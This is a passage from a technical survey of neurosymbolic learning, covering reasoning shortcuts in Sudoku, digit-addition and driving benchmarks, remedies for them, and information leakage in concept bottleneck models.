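Chang and colleagues had left these labels in place, so the data still contained enough information to name the digits, even though the symmetry meant that the rules did not help. Marconato and colleagues count SATNet's failure among the early observations of reasoning shortcuts, though strictly speaking a shortcut gives right answers and SATNet gave none. In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) explain the failure more specifically. SATNet had to learn what the symbols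 meant and how they were related at the same time, and training could get stuck at many wrong combinations of the two.

### Shapes first, names second

Their repair separates the tasks.

1. A network called InfoGAN sorts the images into nine groups without any labels. In successful runs, about 95% of the images land in the group that matches their digit. A smaller classifier then learns to reproduce the groups.
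2. SATNet trains on the group numbers. It doesn't matter that group 4 may contain the 7s, since the rules hold under any renaming. Topan and colleagues confirmed that renaming the digits left the accuracy of an already trained SATNet unchanged.
3. During this training, a special loss compares SATNet's predictions for the empty cells with their labels. For group i and digit j it calculates exp(−BCE), where BCE (binary cross-entropy) measures the mismatch between the cells that SATNet assigns to group i and the cells with label j. The result is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a poor one. Together, these numbers form a dictionary from groups to digits.
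4. Once the dictionary is clear, the researchers freeze it and train the whole system in the ordinary way.

In the third step SATNet gets only 22.3% of the cells right, about twice the rate of guessing, but this is enough to establish the dictionary. The final system performs almost as well as SATNet did with the leak. The table gives the percentage of test boards completed correctly:

| System | With labels for the images | Without |
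|---|---|---|
| SATNet, as first published | 63.2 | – |
| SATNet, ten runs by Chang and colleagues | 11.9 | 0 |
| SATNet, code corrected by Topan and colleagues | 66.5 | 0 |
| SATNet with grouping first | – | 64.8 |

The third row differs from the second because Topan and colleagues fixed a bug in the derivative calculation and changed how the labels reached the classifier. These changes made the leaky version reliable but did not improve the version without the leak.

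The repair's later steps fail if the first step puts fewer than about 88% of the images in the right group, and four out of ten InfoGAN runs fell below that threshold. The method therefore suits handwritten digits, which mostly differ in shape, better than concepts that look alike. It also requires knowing in advance that there are nine groups.

Labelling a few images often failed to teach the network the correct class names, though in principle it should also be enough. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, used 4-by-4 boards with photographs of airplanes, cars, birds and cats in place of the digits. They supplied the rules, which leave 4! = 24 ways of naming the classes, and revealed the true class of the top-left photograph on some or all of the 250 training boards. All eight runs learned the classes when every board had this label, but only two of eight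 did with 50 labelled boards, and one of eight with five. The other runs satisfied every rule and every revealed label on their training boards, but their concept accuracy was between 0.4% and 54%.

The revealed labels covered all four classes, so a network that gave every photograph of a class the same name could have satisfied them only by using the right names. The unsuccessful networks must therefore have given different names to photographs of the same class. The analysis of digit addition assumed that a network treats all images of a digit alike, but a large network training on 4,000 photographs evidently doesn't have to.

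### Symbol correctness

In *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, Bembenek and Murray (2024) give precise names to the two ways such a system can be right. Let s(x) be the symbols the network extracts from an input x, α(x) the true symbols, p the program in the symbolic layer, and o(x) the right answer.

- The system is *output correct* on x if p(s(x)) = o(x).
- It is *symbol correct* on x if s(x) = α(x).

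If the program is right, symbol correctness implies output correctness, but the shortcuts in digit addition show that the output can be correct even when the symbols are wrong. Label accuracy measures output correctness, and concept accuracy measures symbol correctness, though more leniently if it gives credit for each correct symbol separately.

Whether misnamed digits lower a system's accuracy depends on the task. In board completion, a classifier that reads every 3 as a 7 causes the solver to write 7 in empty cells labeled 3, which lowers label accuracy. If the system only has to judge whether a full board is valid, renaming the digits doesn't change the answer, so accuracy stays the same. The inference algorithm in *DPNL* (2026) learns this second task. It judges 91.2% of 4-by-4 boards correctly. On 9-by-9 boards, the exact calculation runs out of time, but an approximate version judges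 75.7% correctly.

Bembenek and Murray argue that a satisfactory explanation requires symbol correctness. The trace "4 + 4 = 8" for images of a 3 and a 5 is misleading in the same way as the red light in the pedestrian example. Without symbol correctness, a proof that the sum is at least as large as either digit applies only to the digits the network predicted. Symbol correctness also matters for reuse. If a programmer replaces addition with subtraction, a symbol-correct system gives −2 for these images, while the system that reads both digits as 4 gives 0.

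Their argument about training starts from an ideal procedure that knows the true symbols and corrects the network directly. A real procedure has only two imperfect substitutes: the answer, which narrows the symbols down to a set of candidates, and the network's current guesses. Training methods differ mainly in how far they trust the guesses. Bembenek and Murray compared three of them on digit addition, and counted the runs in which symbol accuracy ended at least 30 percentage points below output accuracy:

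| How the method chooses among candidates | 100 random starting networks | Only pairs of equal digits, good starting network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights all of them by the network's probabilities | 6 | 0 |
| Takes the one closest to the network's guess | 7 | 0 |
| Takes one partly at random | 0 | 10 |

The first method is essentially DeepProbLog's. In the bad runs, the network typically read a digit d sometimes as d + k and sometimes as d − k, which gave the right sum about half of the time. Such a reading can't fit all the sums, so a unique solution would have ruled it out if training had reached a perfect fit, but these runs got stuck before that. Methods that rely on the network's predictions do badly when those predictions start out poor, and the random method does badly when the data is more restricted than it assumes.

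### Written rules and learned rules

The claim that hard constraints make neural systems more controllable depends on a person writing the specification. Writing the rules of Sudoku is easy, but applying them exactly to uncertain readings of the images is difficult. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* reports that no existing compiler can turn the 9-by-9 rules into a circuit of manageable size in reasonable time. Newer methods avoid the full calculation, and *Casper* reports getting 66% of boards correct, compared with 25% for the best competing method.

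When a system learns the rules, control depends on whether a person can read and check them. SATNet's rules are hard to read and check. Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* that an attempt to extract explicit rules from SATNet worked on 4-by-4 boards but produced hundreds of thousands of clauses on 9-by-9 ones, which made the puzzles unsolvable in practice.

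Their own system learns a simpler kind of rule. A small network takes the coordinates of two cells and outputs a 9-by-9 table with a cost for each pair of digits. For two cells in the same row, the table should penalise equal digits and nothing else. For two unrelated cells, it should contain only zeros. An exact solver then finds the board with the lowest total cost.

Training this network to predict each cell from the other 80 fails completely. Once the network has learned the row rule, it can work out any cell from the other eight in its row, so the loss is close to zero and it never learns the column and box rules. Defresne and colleagues therefore ignore ten randomly chosen cells in each prediction, so that the row alone is often not enough. After training on 100 boards, their system solved all 1,000 test boards with 17 filled cells, the smallest number that can determine a unique solution.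 SATNet solved about 86% of such boards after training on 9,000.

The researchers then turned the learned costs into hard constraints by forbidding costly pairs of digits that never occurred in the training boards. This left exactly 810 constraints, one for each pair of cells that share a row, column or box. A person can check that this list matches the rules of Sudoku, which is stronger evidence that the system learned them than a test score would be. A user can also add constraints without retraining.

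In the visual version, Defresne and colleagues withheld the labels of the images. During training, the solver deduces the missing digits from the labelled cells and the rules learned so far, and the classifier trains on these deductions. The rules alone can't determine which digit an image shows, but together with the labelled cells they can. The resulting classifier reads 98.8% of digits correctly. The solver gets 69% to 73% of boards right when it has to accept every reading, and 92% to 93% when it may overrule readings that conflict with the rules, which is well above SATNet's supposed ceiling. Here the rules improve the digit readings as well as the solutions, although the solver can miss a misread digit that still leads to a valid board.

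## Driving decisions: when "red light" comes to mean "pedestrian"

The Sudoku solver can correct a misread digit because every digit has to fit with many others. The rule in the driving example constrains its concepts far less. The realistic version of this example is BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images labelled with the safe actions (move forward, stop, turn left or turn right). It has 16,082 training images and 4,572 test images (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*). The concept extractor outputs 21 yes-or-no concepts, and the rules turn these into actions. For example, a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle requires the car to stop, and a car that has to stop may not move forward. Each image also has human labels for the concepts, which researchers can withhold during training and use afterwards to check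 what the network has learned.

Two concepts are enough to show the problem. The table lists every possible scene and two ways a network can mislabel it. In the first, the network swaps the two names. In the second, it outputs "red light" for either object and never outputs "pedestrian".

| In the scene | Correct decision | Names swapped | Both called "red light" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither: go | neither: go |
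| Red light only | stop | "pedestrian": stop | "red light": stop |
| Pedestrian only | stop | "red light": stop | "red light": stop |
| Both | stop | both: stop | "red light": stop |

Every decision is correct in all three columns. One combination of concepts leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so the formula from the section on digit addition gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 readings that fit, 26 of them wrong. More images would not rule out the wrong ones, because the table already contains every kind of scene.

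### The same concepts in an ambulance

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes what can happen when somebody reuses such a network. Suppose a car's network has learned to label both pedestrians and red lights "red light". As in the example from the first section, the car stops correctly for a pedestrian, but the network outputs "red light". An engineer then installs the network in an ambulance and replaces the rule. In an emergency, the ambulance may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. The new rule is correct, and the symbolic layer applies it exactly. But when a pedestrian steps into the road during an emergency, the network outputs "red light" and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

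If the network has swapped the names instead, the ambulance also drives on towards a lone pedestrian, and it stops needlessly at red lights on empty roads.

The ambulance always satisfies its specification as the symbolic layer evaluates it, so validity stays at 100%. Label accuracy on the original task does not reveal the shortcut either. The shortcut damages the explanation, makes the concepts harder to reuse, and makes it unsafe to replace a rule, which is one of the main ways a person can control such a system. It also undermines formal verification, as Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2026 overview, because proofs about the vehicle, like the one about digit sums, cover only the network's symbols.

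### Decision scores and concept scores

In the 2023 experiments on BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog because it was the only system in their comparison that guarantees compliance with the rules. They measured F1 scores, which combine the share of "yes" outputs that are right with the share of true cases that the network finds. Plain accuracy would be misleading for rare concepts, since a network that never reported a pedestrian would be right about most images. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent:

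| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With concept labels and an entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels alone, rules added afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Adding concept labels raises the concept score by 21 points but lowers the action score by about three. Anyone choosing a system by its decisions alone would therefore pick one that is much worse at predicting concepts. The researchers also compared the true and predicted combinations of concepts. For some actions, the network trained without concept labels predicted the same combination for every scene that led to the action, much like the last column of the truth table.

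Shortcuts explain only part of the shortfall. Even with concept labels the score is only about 60%, so some concepts must be hard to recognise or badly labelled. For turning left, annotators had marked necessary concepts as absent in many images, and the network learned to leave them out. The 21 points gained from concept labels are therefore a better estimate of the harm done by shortcuts than the full gap between 39.4% and 100%. The action score of 71% is also well short of the perfect fit that the strict definition of a reasoning shortcut requires.

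BDD-OIA contains no ambulances, so Bortolotti and colleagues built a synthetic counterpart, SDD-OIA, as part of their benchmark suite, rsbench. Its generator chooses an action, then a set of concepts that leads to it, and then renders a three-dimensional street scene with those concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of system under the normal rules and tested them again under the emergency rule. These are again average F1 scores over ten runs, in percent:

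| System | Actions | Concepts | Actions under the emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

Logic Tensor Networks train with a fuzzy relaxation of the rules. The concept bottleneck model, which the next section covers, had concept labels for about 700 images and a learned final layer instead of the rules. CLIP is pretrained on captioned images. The last two systems have no named concepts, so the researchers had to estimate them from the networks' internal activations, which adds noise to their concept scores.

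DeepProbLog loses 18 points under the emergency rule, while the plain network loses 46, so the explicit rules help somewhat in the new situation. But the network using CLIP, which has no symbolic layer, does better than both rule-based systems. On this test, good general-purpose image features helped more than a rule that an engineer can replace.

### Four causes

The number of readings that fit the training data shows where shortcuts come from. In a slightly simplified notation, Marconato and colleagues count

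the readings α in A for which β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

Here α(g) is the network's output for the true combination g, β again stands for the rules, and A is the set of readings the network can learn.

The rules are one cause. "Red light or pedestrian" treats the two concepts alike, so exchanging them changes nothing.

Gaps in the training data add to the problem because they can lead to wrong decisions as well as false explanations. Suppose the training images never show a red light and a pedestrian together. The network can then read that scene in any of four ways, and the number of interpretations that fit the data rises from 27 to 36. In nine of these, the network mistakes "both" for "neither", and the car would drive on. In rsbench, the counting program countrss finds 24 solutions for the parity of three bits when the training set is complete, and 192 when it contains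 a single example.

The training objective determines what counts as a good fit. It usually rewards correct actions, without checking whether the learned concepts match the true ones.

The last cause is the extractor's flexibility. A network that processes the whole street scene can make any output respond to any object. Suppose instead that the "red light" output depended only on red lights and the "pedestrian" output only on pedestrians. The empty road would require both outputs to be false when their objects are absent. A scene with only a pedestrian requires a stop, which only the "pedestrian" output could then cause, so that output would have to be true. The same argument applies to "red light", so only the intended reading would remain.

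### What the remedies cost and achieve

An expert can add rules to reduce the number of readings that fit, but the right rules may not exist. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes the rules as a matrix and reports far fewer shortcuts on variants of digit addition. Takemura and Inoue credit the direct link between each network output and one logical statement. But in their main example, the rule for the sum 5 requires the images to show a 2 and a 3, in that order. This is in effect a concept label written as a rule, and no such rule is available for a street scene where there could be several reasons to stop.

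Training on several tasks at once is often more practical. If the car also learns from emergency drives, its concepts have to give the right decision under both rules. Only a lone red light means "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency. A pedestrian means "stop" in both cases, with or without a red light. This leaves 1 × 1 × 2² = 4 of the 27 readings, and the pedestrian is identified correctly in all four. Three of them are wrong only about whether there is also a red light, which is harmless for the ambulance.

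Marconato and colleagues tested this idea with three pairs of handwritten digits. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0% when it was trained only on their sums, 37.6% when it was trained only on their products, and 99.8% when it was trained on both. This approach requires a second set of labels, for a task that uses the same concepts and distinguishes those the first task lets the model confuse.

Concept labels rule out wrong readings directly. In the two-concept example, labelling the scene with only a pedestrian reduces the 27 readings to nine, and labelling all the stop scenes leaves one. But Marconato and colleagues showed in their short 2023 paper that the number of labelled combinations needed to exclude every shortcut grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about two million possible combinations, although the rules and the real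 world exclude many.

Reconstruction needs no extra labels. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the concepts and some additional variables for style. If the extractor labels both objects "red light", the concepts don't show which one the decoder should draw. Perfect reconstruction excludes readings that merge different scenes, but it still allows readings that swap them. This leaves 3! = 6 of the 27 readings, or two if one stop scene also has concept labels. For the parity of three bits, the number of readings falls from 65,536 to 576. A busy street is also much harder to reconstruct than a digit.

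An entropy term works like the penalty for uneven use of symbols in the digit experiments. On BDD-OIA it raised the concept score by about nine points without making the decisions worse. Its weakness is that concepts may not occur equally often in real scenes, since most images don't contain a stop sign.

Separating the concepts in the architecture works very well when the input allows it. Marconato and colleagues collected 30 nearly perfect DeepProbLog runs on ordinary digit addition in which one network processed both images together, and 96.7% of them had learned a shortcut. None had when the network processed each image separately. But a street scene doesn't come in separate pieces, and a program would already have to recognise the pedestrians to cut them out.

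Separation also fails when the data has large gaps. MNIST-EvenOdd is a version of digit addition that uses only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. DeepProbLog read the images separately and still had a concept score of 0.1%. Reconstruction, entropy and a limited number of concept labels each left the score at 0.1% when used alone. Entropy and concept labels together raised it to 88.0%, and all three raised it to 96.2%. With the same three remedies, a system using the semantic loss reached only 47.2%, so a combination that works for one system may not work for another.

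*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) tries to get more out of very few labels by using one labelled image per concept, along with altered copies of it.

1. The network turns every image into a point in an abstract space. The average of a concept's labelled points is its prototype.
2. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the higher the probability of that concept.
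3. A program looks up combinations of concepts that the rules allow for the known answer. For two images with the sum 10, these include 4 + 6 and 2 + 8.
4. The prototypes determine how much weight each combination gets, and the network trains towards the weighted result.

When tested on MNIST-EvenOdd with pairs of one even and one odd digit, which never occurred in training, the method read 96.4% of the digits correctly and got 93.0% of the sums right. A similar search without prototypes read only 27.3% of the digits correctly. An earlier prototype method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) reached 85.4% and varied more between runs. On 4-by-4 Sudoku boards, digit accuracy fell from 98.6% to 90.0% without the prototypes, and to 73.0% when the method kept only one candidate combination instead of several.

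One labelled 4 helps a lot because handwritten 4s look alike. Pedestrians vary much more, and the prototype may have to represent them at any distance and in any light. Galván-López and colleagues leave BDD-OIA to future work. Marconato and colleagues conclude in their 2026 overview that finding an effective remedy that doesn't require much labelling is still an open problem.

### Making the doubt visible

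If the data don't determine what a concept means, the system can at least give that concept low confidence, so users know not to rely on it. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) do this in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* by averaging the predictions of several networks, called an ensemble. They train the networks one after another to predict the correct labels, with an additional term in the objective that rewards each network for predicting different concepts from the earlier ones.

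Suppose one network labels both red lights and pedestrians "red light", and another labels both "pedestrian". Both recognise green lights correctly. The average of their predictions is confident about green lights, and for a red light or a pedestrian it gives each of those two concepts a probability of one half. It still can't tell the two apart, but its uncertainty now shows which concepts it confuses.

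To test this, the researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and the share of its predictions that are right. On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error from 84% to 58% across all concepts, and from 75% to 14% for the concepts behind moving forward and stopping. The overall error is still high, so a user could not trust the system's confidence in every concept. Users also can't judge the concepts by the system's confidence in its final answer. On MNIST-Half, the digit task with only four training sums, DeepProbLog's calibration error was 2% for the sums and 69% for the digits.

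An ensemble of five to ten networks was enough in these experiments, but training time grows with every network. The ensemble's uncertainty can also help identify where labels would be most useful. In a task with coloured shapes, the researchers began with ten labelled red squares and then chose more objects to label. Concept accuracy passed 90% with 50 labels chosen by the ensemble's uncertainty, but levelled off at around 75% when they chose at random or used the uncertainty of a single DeepProbLog model.

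### Why independent predictions can't express "one of the two"

A single network would be cheaper than an ensemble, but most neurosymbolic systems predict each concept independently, and this limits the kinds of doubt they can express. Suppose the car should stop, and the system can't determine whether the reason is a red light or a pedestrian. It should give "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a probability of one half each. Each concept then has a probability of 0.5. If the system treats them as independent, it gets:

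| Combination | Intended doubt | Independent predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Red light only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "stop" | 1 | 0.75 |

Half of the probability has gone to "both" or "neither", and the car is no longer certain to stop. With probabilities r for "red light" and p for "pedestrian", P(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p), which equals 1 only if r or p is 1. To fit the training label perfectly, the network has to set r or p to 1, even if it has no evidence for which one. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved more generally that the usual objectives push independent predictions towards overconfidence. They also showed that these objectives are hard to optimise because the best solutions are often disconnected.

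van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, tested the stricter case of two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, with a label that only tells whether they differ. All 20 training runs learned to predict the label. Eleven had swapped the digits and nine had not, about what one would expect from tossing a coin, and the networks were highly confident either way. The researchers then used a network that looks at both images and gives a separate probability to each of the four combinations. With an objective that favours spreading probability evenly over the combinations allowed by the label, it gave 0.5 to each of the two possible readings and still predicted the label correctly.

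The special objective is necessary because a more flexible network can also become overconfident under the ordinary one. Listing every combination of 21 concepts is impractical, so van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, predict the concepts over several steps instead. All concepts start out hidden. At each step, the network predicts the hidden ones independently of one another, but takes into account those already revealed. For the doubtful stop, it might first reveal "red light" as true or false with equal probability. It can then make "pedestrian" false if "red light" is true, and true otherwise, so every sample contains exactly one of the two. To reach a decision, the system draws many samples, applies the rules to each, and takes the most frequent answer.

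On MNIST-Half, the better calibrated of two versions raised concept accuracy from DeepProbLog's 42.8% to 71.2% and cut the calibration error from 69.4% to 4.6%. But on sums that were absent from training it was right only 28.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for DeepProbLog. The results on BDD-OIA are more mixed (F1 scores and calibration error in percent):

| System | Actions | Concepts | Calibration error of concepts |
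|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 63.7 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| BEARS | 60.8 | 19.3 | 16.0 |
| Diffusion model | 61.7 | 18.5 | 18.9 |

The diffusion model makes slightly better decisions than the ensemble, but its concept recognition and calibration are slightly worse. Neither comes close to recognising the concepts reliably. DeepProbLog's concept score is far below the 39.4% in the 2023 experiments, so scores on this dataset are only comparable within one paper.

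Researchers disagree about how serious the independence problem is. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) argue that the original criticism relied on an atypical setting. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this objection uses a problem without reasoning shortcuts, which could not have shown the difficulty. Marra and colleagues answer that independence is a modelling choice, and that even DeepProbLog can express dependent concepts through a shared cause. For example, a programmer could add a hidden coin toss to the driving program and write rules that make "red light" true for heads and "pedestrian" true for tails. Exactly one of the two concepts would then always be true, even though the toss is a single independent variable.

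Van Krieken and colleagues accept that this is possible but object that researchers rarely do it, because the standard benchmarks come with fixed programs. The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics, and the limitation applies to most systems as people build them, not to the languages they use.

Predicting concepts independently also does little harm when the image shows every concept clearly and only one reading fits. On four-digit addition, which has no shortcuts, the diffusion model got 92.5% of the sums right and a comparable method with independent predictions got 92.6%. Driving often doesn't meet these conditions. If a lorry blocks the view and the traffic ahead has stopped, the light may be red or somebody may be crossing. Even a system with perfectly grounded concepts would then need to represent that one of the two is probably true.

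## Concept bottlenecks: labels for the symbols instead of rules

On the driving images, human labels for the concepts improved the concept score more than an entropy term did. A concept bottleneck model relies entirely on such labels and has no rules. One network predicts the named concepts, and a second, usually much smaller network learns from examples to predict the answer from them. Without a written specification, the design guarantees nothing about the output, and a person can control it only by correcting concepts. The model still has readable symbols between its two networks, so it is a good way to test the interpretability claim separately.

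### Bird species and arthritic knees

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for modern networks and tried it on two tasks. The first uses 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour or beak shape. The second uses 36,369 knee X-rays that radiologists had graded from 0 to 3 for arthritis severity. Radiologists also labelled its ten concepts, which include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

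The researchers took an ordinary image network, resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and trained these units to match the labels. For the birds, the final part was a single linear layer, which multiplies each concept by a weight and adds up the results. They trained the two parts in three ways:

- *Independent*: the final layer learns from the true concepts and meets the predicted ones only after training.
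- *Sequential*: the concept extractor trains first, and the final layer then learns from its predictions.
- *Joint*: both parts train together on the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ is a weight that the designer chooses.

The table compares them with a standard network that ignores the concepts. The X-ray column gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the predicted grade.

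| Training | X-ray grade, RMSE | Bird species wrong, % | Bird concepts wrong, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5 | – |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck models were as accurate as the standard network, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. On the birds, the bottleneck models were two to seven percentage points less accurate. Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the bird concepts from the standard network's internal activations after training, and got 9.3% of them wrong, about three times the bottleneck models' error rate.

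### Correcting the concepts

Koh and colleagues then replaced predicted concepts with the true ones and recomputed the answer with the final layer. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all those about wing colour, and accuracy rose substantially only after several such corrections. The independent model gained the most, presumably because its final layer had been trained on true concepts.

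Replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error of one X-ray model, which was trained jointly with λ = 0.01, a setting that gave the concepts little weight in training. Its units still had their concept names, but the final layer was using them for something else.

No radiologist took part in these experiments. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, and for the birds, Koh and colleagues assumed that a person never misidentifies a concept. They acknowledge that only careful human studies could show that a radiologist and a model do better together than either does alone.

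A person can also correct how a system uses a concept. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) begins with a network trained on images in which each digit had its own colour. It got 100% of the training images right but only 23% of the test images, in which the colours no longer matched. A heat map of the important pixels highlighted the digit but could not show whether its shape or its colour mattered. The paper's system first describes a scene as a set of objects, each with a shape, size, material and colour. A user can then give feedback such as "never focus on the color", which becomes a penalty in further training. This is only a soft constraint, but a user could hardly give such feedback without named concepts.

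### Information in the decimals

The harmful corrections have a common cause, called leakage. The final layer usually receives each concept as a probability or a similar score, and such a number can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true concepts can't tell them apart. But suppose the extractor gives "fur" a slightly higher probability for cats and "tail" a slightly higher one for dogs, and the final layer has learned to compute the score 200 × (fur − tail) and convert it into a probability:

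| Image | "fur" | "tail" | Score | P(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.98 | 0.97 | +2 | 0.88 |
| Dog | 0.97 | 0.98 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Dog, with "fur" corrected to 1 | 1 | 0.98 | +4 | 0.98 |

The model gives both animals the right label, and its concepts appear as "fur, tail" for both. In the last row, a user correctly confirms that the dog has fur, and the answer changes to "cat".

Joint training rewards this code. If both concepts had a probability of 0.98, the concept loss for an image would be 0.040 (the sum of the two negative logarithms), and lowering one of them to 0.97 raises it to 0.051. In return, the loss on the answer falls from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.13. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

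I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where c stands for the concepts as zeros and ones, ĉ for their probabilities, and H for the remaining uncertainty about the answer y. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the example leaks one bit, which is everything there is to know about the answer.

Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell from the two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. Neither concept was true of any image, so the second network should have done no better than 50%, but it reached 69%. The probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, and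 this distance contains a good deal of information about what the digit looks like.

Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had labels for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they agree. When they disagree, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so nobody who knows only these two concepts can do better than 75%. The jointly trained bottleneck got over 90% right because it had encoded the third concept in the units for the other two, and its final layer was a misleading guide to how much each named concept mattered.

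The rules in the earlier cases prevent this particular failure. A fixed rule such as "red light or pedestrian" uses the decimals only as probabilities and can't learn to decode a hidden message by comparing them. The extractor can change the answer only by changing the probabilities of the named concepts, as it does in a reasoning shortcut.

### Zeros and ones

The obvious remedy is to pass only zeros and ones to the final layer. Researchers call these hard concept values, while soft values are probabilities or scores. Hard values are different from hard constraints, because the final layer can still use them in any way. Comparing hard and soft values directly tests whether a discrete interface makes a system easier to interpret.

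In the simplest cases, hard concept values stop information about the answer from leaking through the concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes tests on artificial data in which the concepts contain no information about the answer. The model with soft values was still highly accurate, but with hard values its accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. The leak partly returned when the researchers averaged soft predictions over several random variants of the network.

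Hard values can also carry unintended information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues invented meaningless concepts by cutting the space of possible images in two at random and labelling each image by the side on which it fell. Networks then had to tell from these concepts alone whether a digit (0, 1, 6 or 7) was even. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

| Number of random concepts | Hard values | Soft values |
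|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

Rounding removes part of the leak, and it removes a larger part when there are more concepts. But a model can still reach 78% accuracy with a hundred meaningless yes-or-no concepts, so good accuracy through a discrete interface is not evidence that the concepts mean anything.

Hard values lower accuracy, and Havasi and colleagues give two reasons. The labelled concepts may leave out something that matters for the answer. The extractor also predicts each concept independently, so it can give a positive probability to an animal with both fur and scales. Unlike a hard model, a soft model can learn to work around this. To make a prediction, their hard model draws combinations of concepts at random according to their probabilities and averages the answers. This is the same weighted sum as in the driving example, with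 a learned final layer in place of the rules. For the cat and the dog, nearly every draw is "fur, tail", so the model correctly gives each animal a probability of about one half.

They keep the concepts discrete and fix both weaknesses. Their extractor predicts the concepts one at a time, using the earlier ones to predict each new one, and it can add a few yes-or-no concepts that have no labels. They report that such models are nearly as accurate as soft ones and respond much better to corrections. Users who need a full explanation can have the model average over the unlabelled concepts, so that they no longer add information from the image.

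Even without leakage, a few corrections to a hard model may not help much. In the comparison in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), hard models started far less accurate than the others and improved slowly over the first few corrections, though they reached high accuracy once most concepts were corrected. That paper's alternative keeps soft values but penalises surplus information in them. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, and its penalty cut the measured leakage about the answer by 30% and the concept error by 51%. It also notes that a final layer too simple for the task can cause leakage, because the extractor compensates for what the layer can't compute. Making the final layer easy to read may therefore make the concepts less trustworthy.

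### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept labels are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga trained two models on the birds with only 22 concepts. One was an independent bottleneck with very little leakage. The other had 500 additional unlabelled units and was also trained to reduce the error in its answer after all the known concepts were set to their true values. The independent model identified 47.6% of the birds and the leaky one 73.3%. They recognised the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model responded better to corrections.

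He then compared the final-layer weights. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra loss, the average was 2.0. He concludes that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way, and that calling it less interpretable means little without saying how to measure interpretability.

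This is good evidence that the named concepts still matter in the leaky model. But the leaky model identifies about 26 percentage points more of the birds, and the information behind this gain must come from units that nobody can read. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can explain everything with an incomplete set of concepts. That is true of explaining the birds, but the 22 concepts do fully explain the answer of a bottleneck without leakage, even a wrong answer, because the model bases it on those concepts alone.

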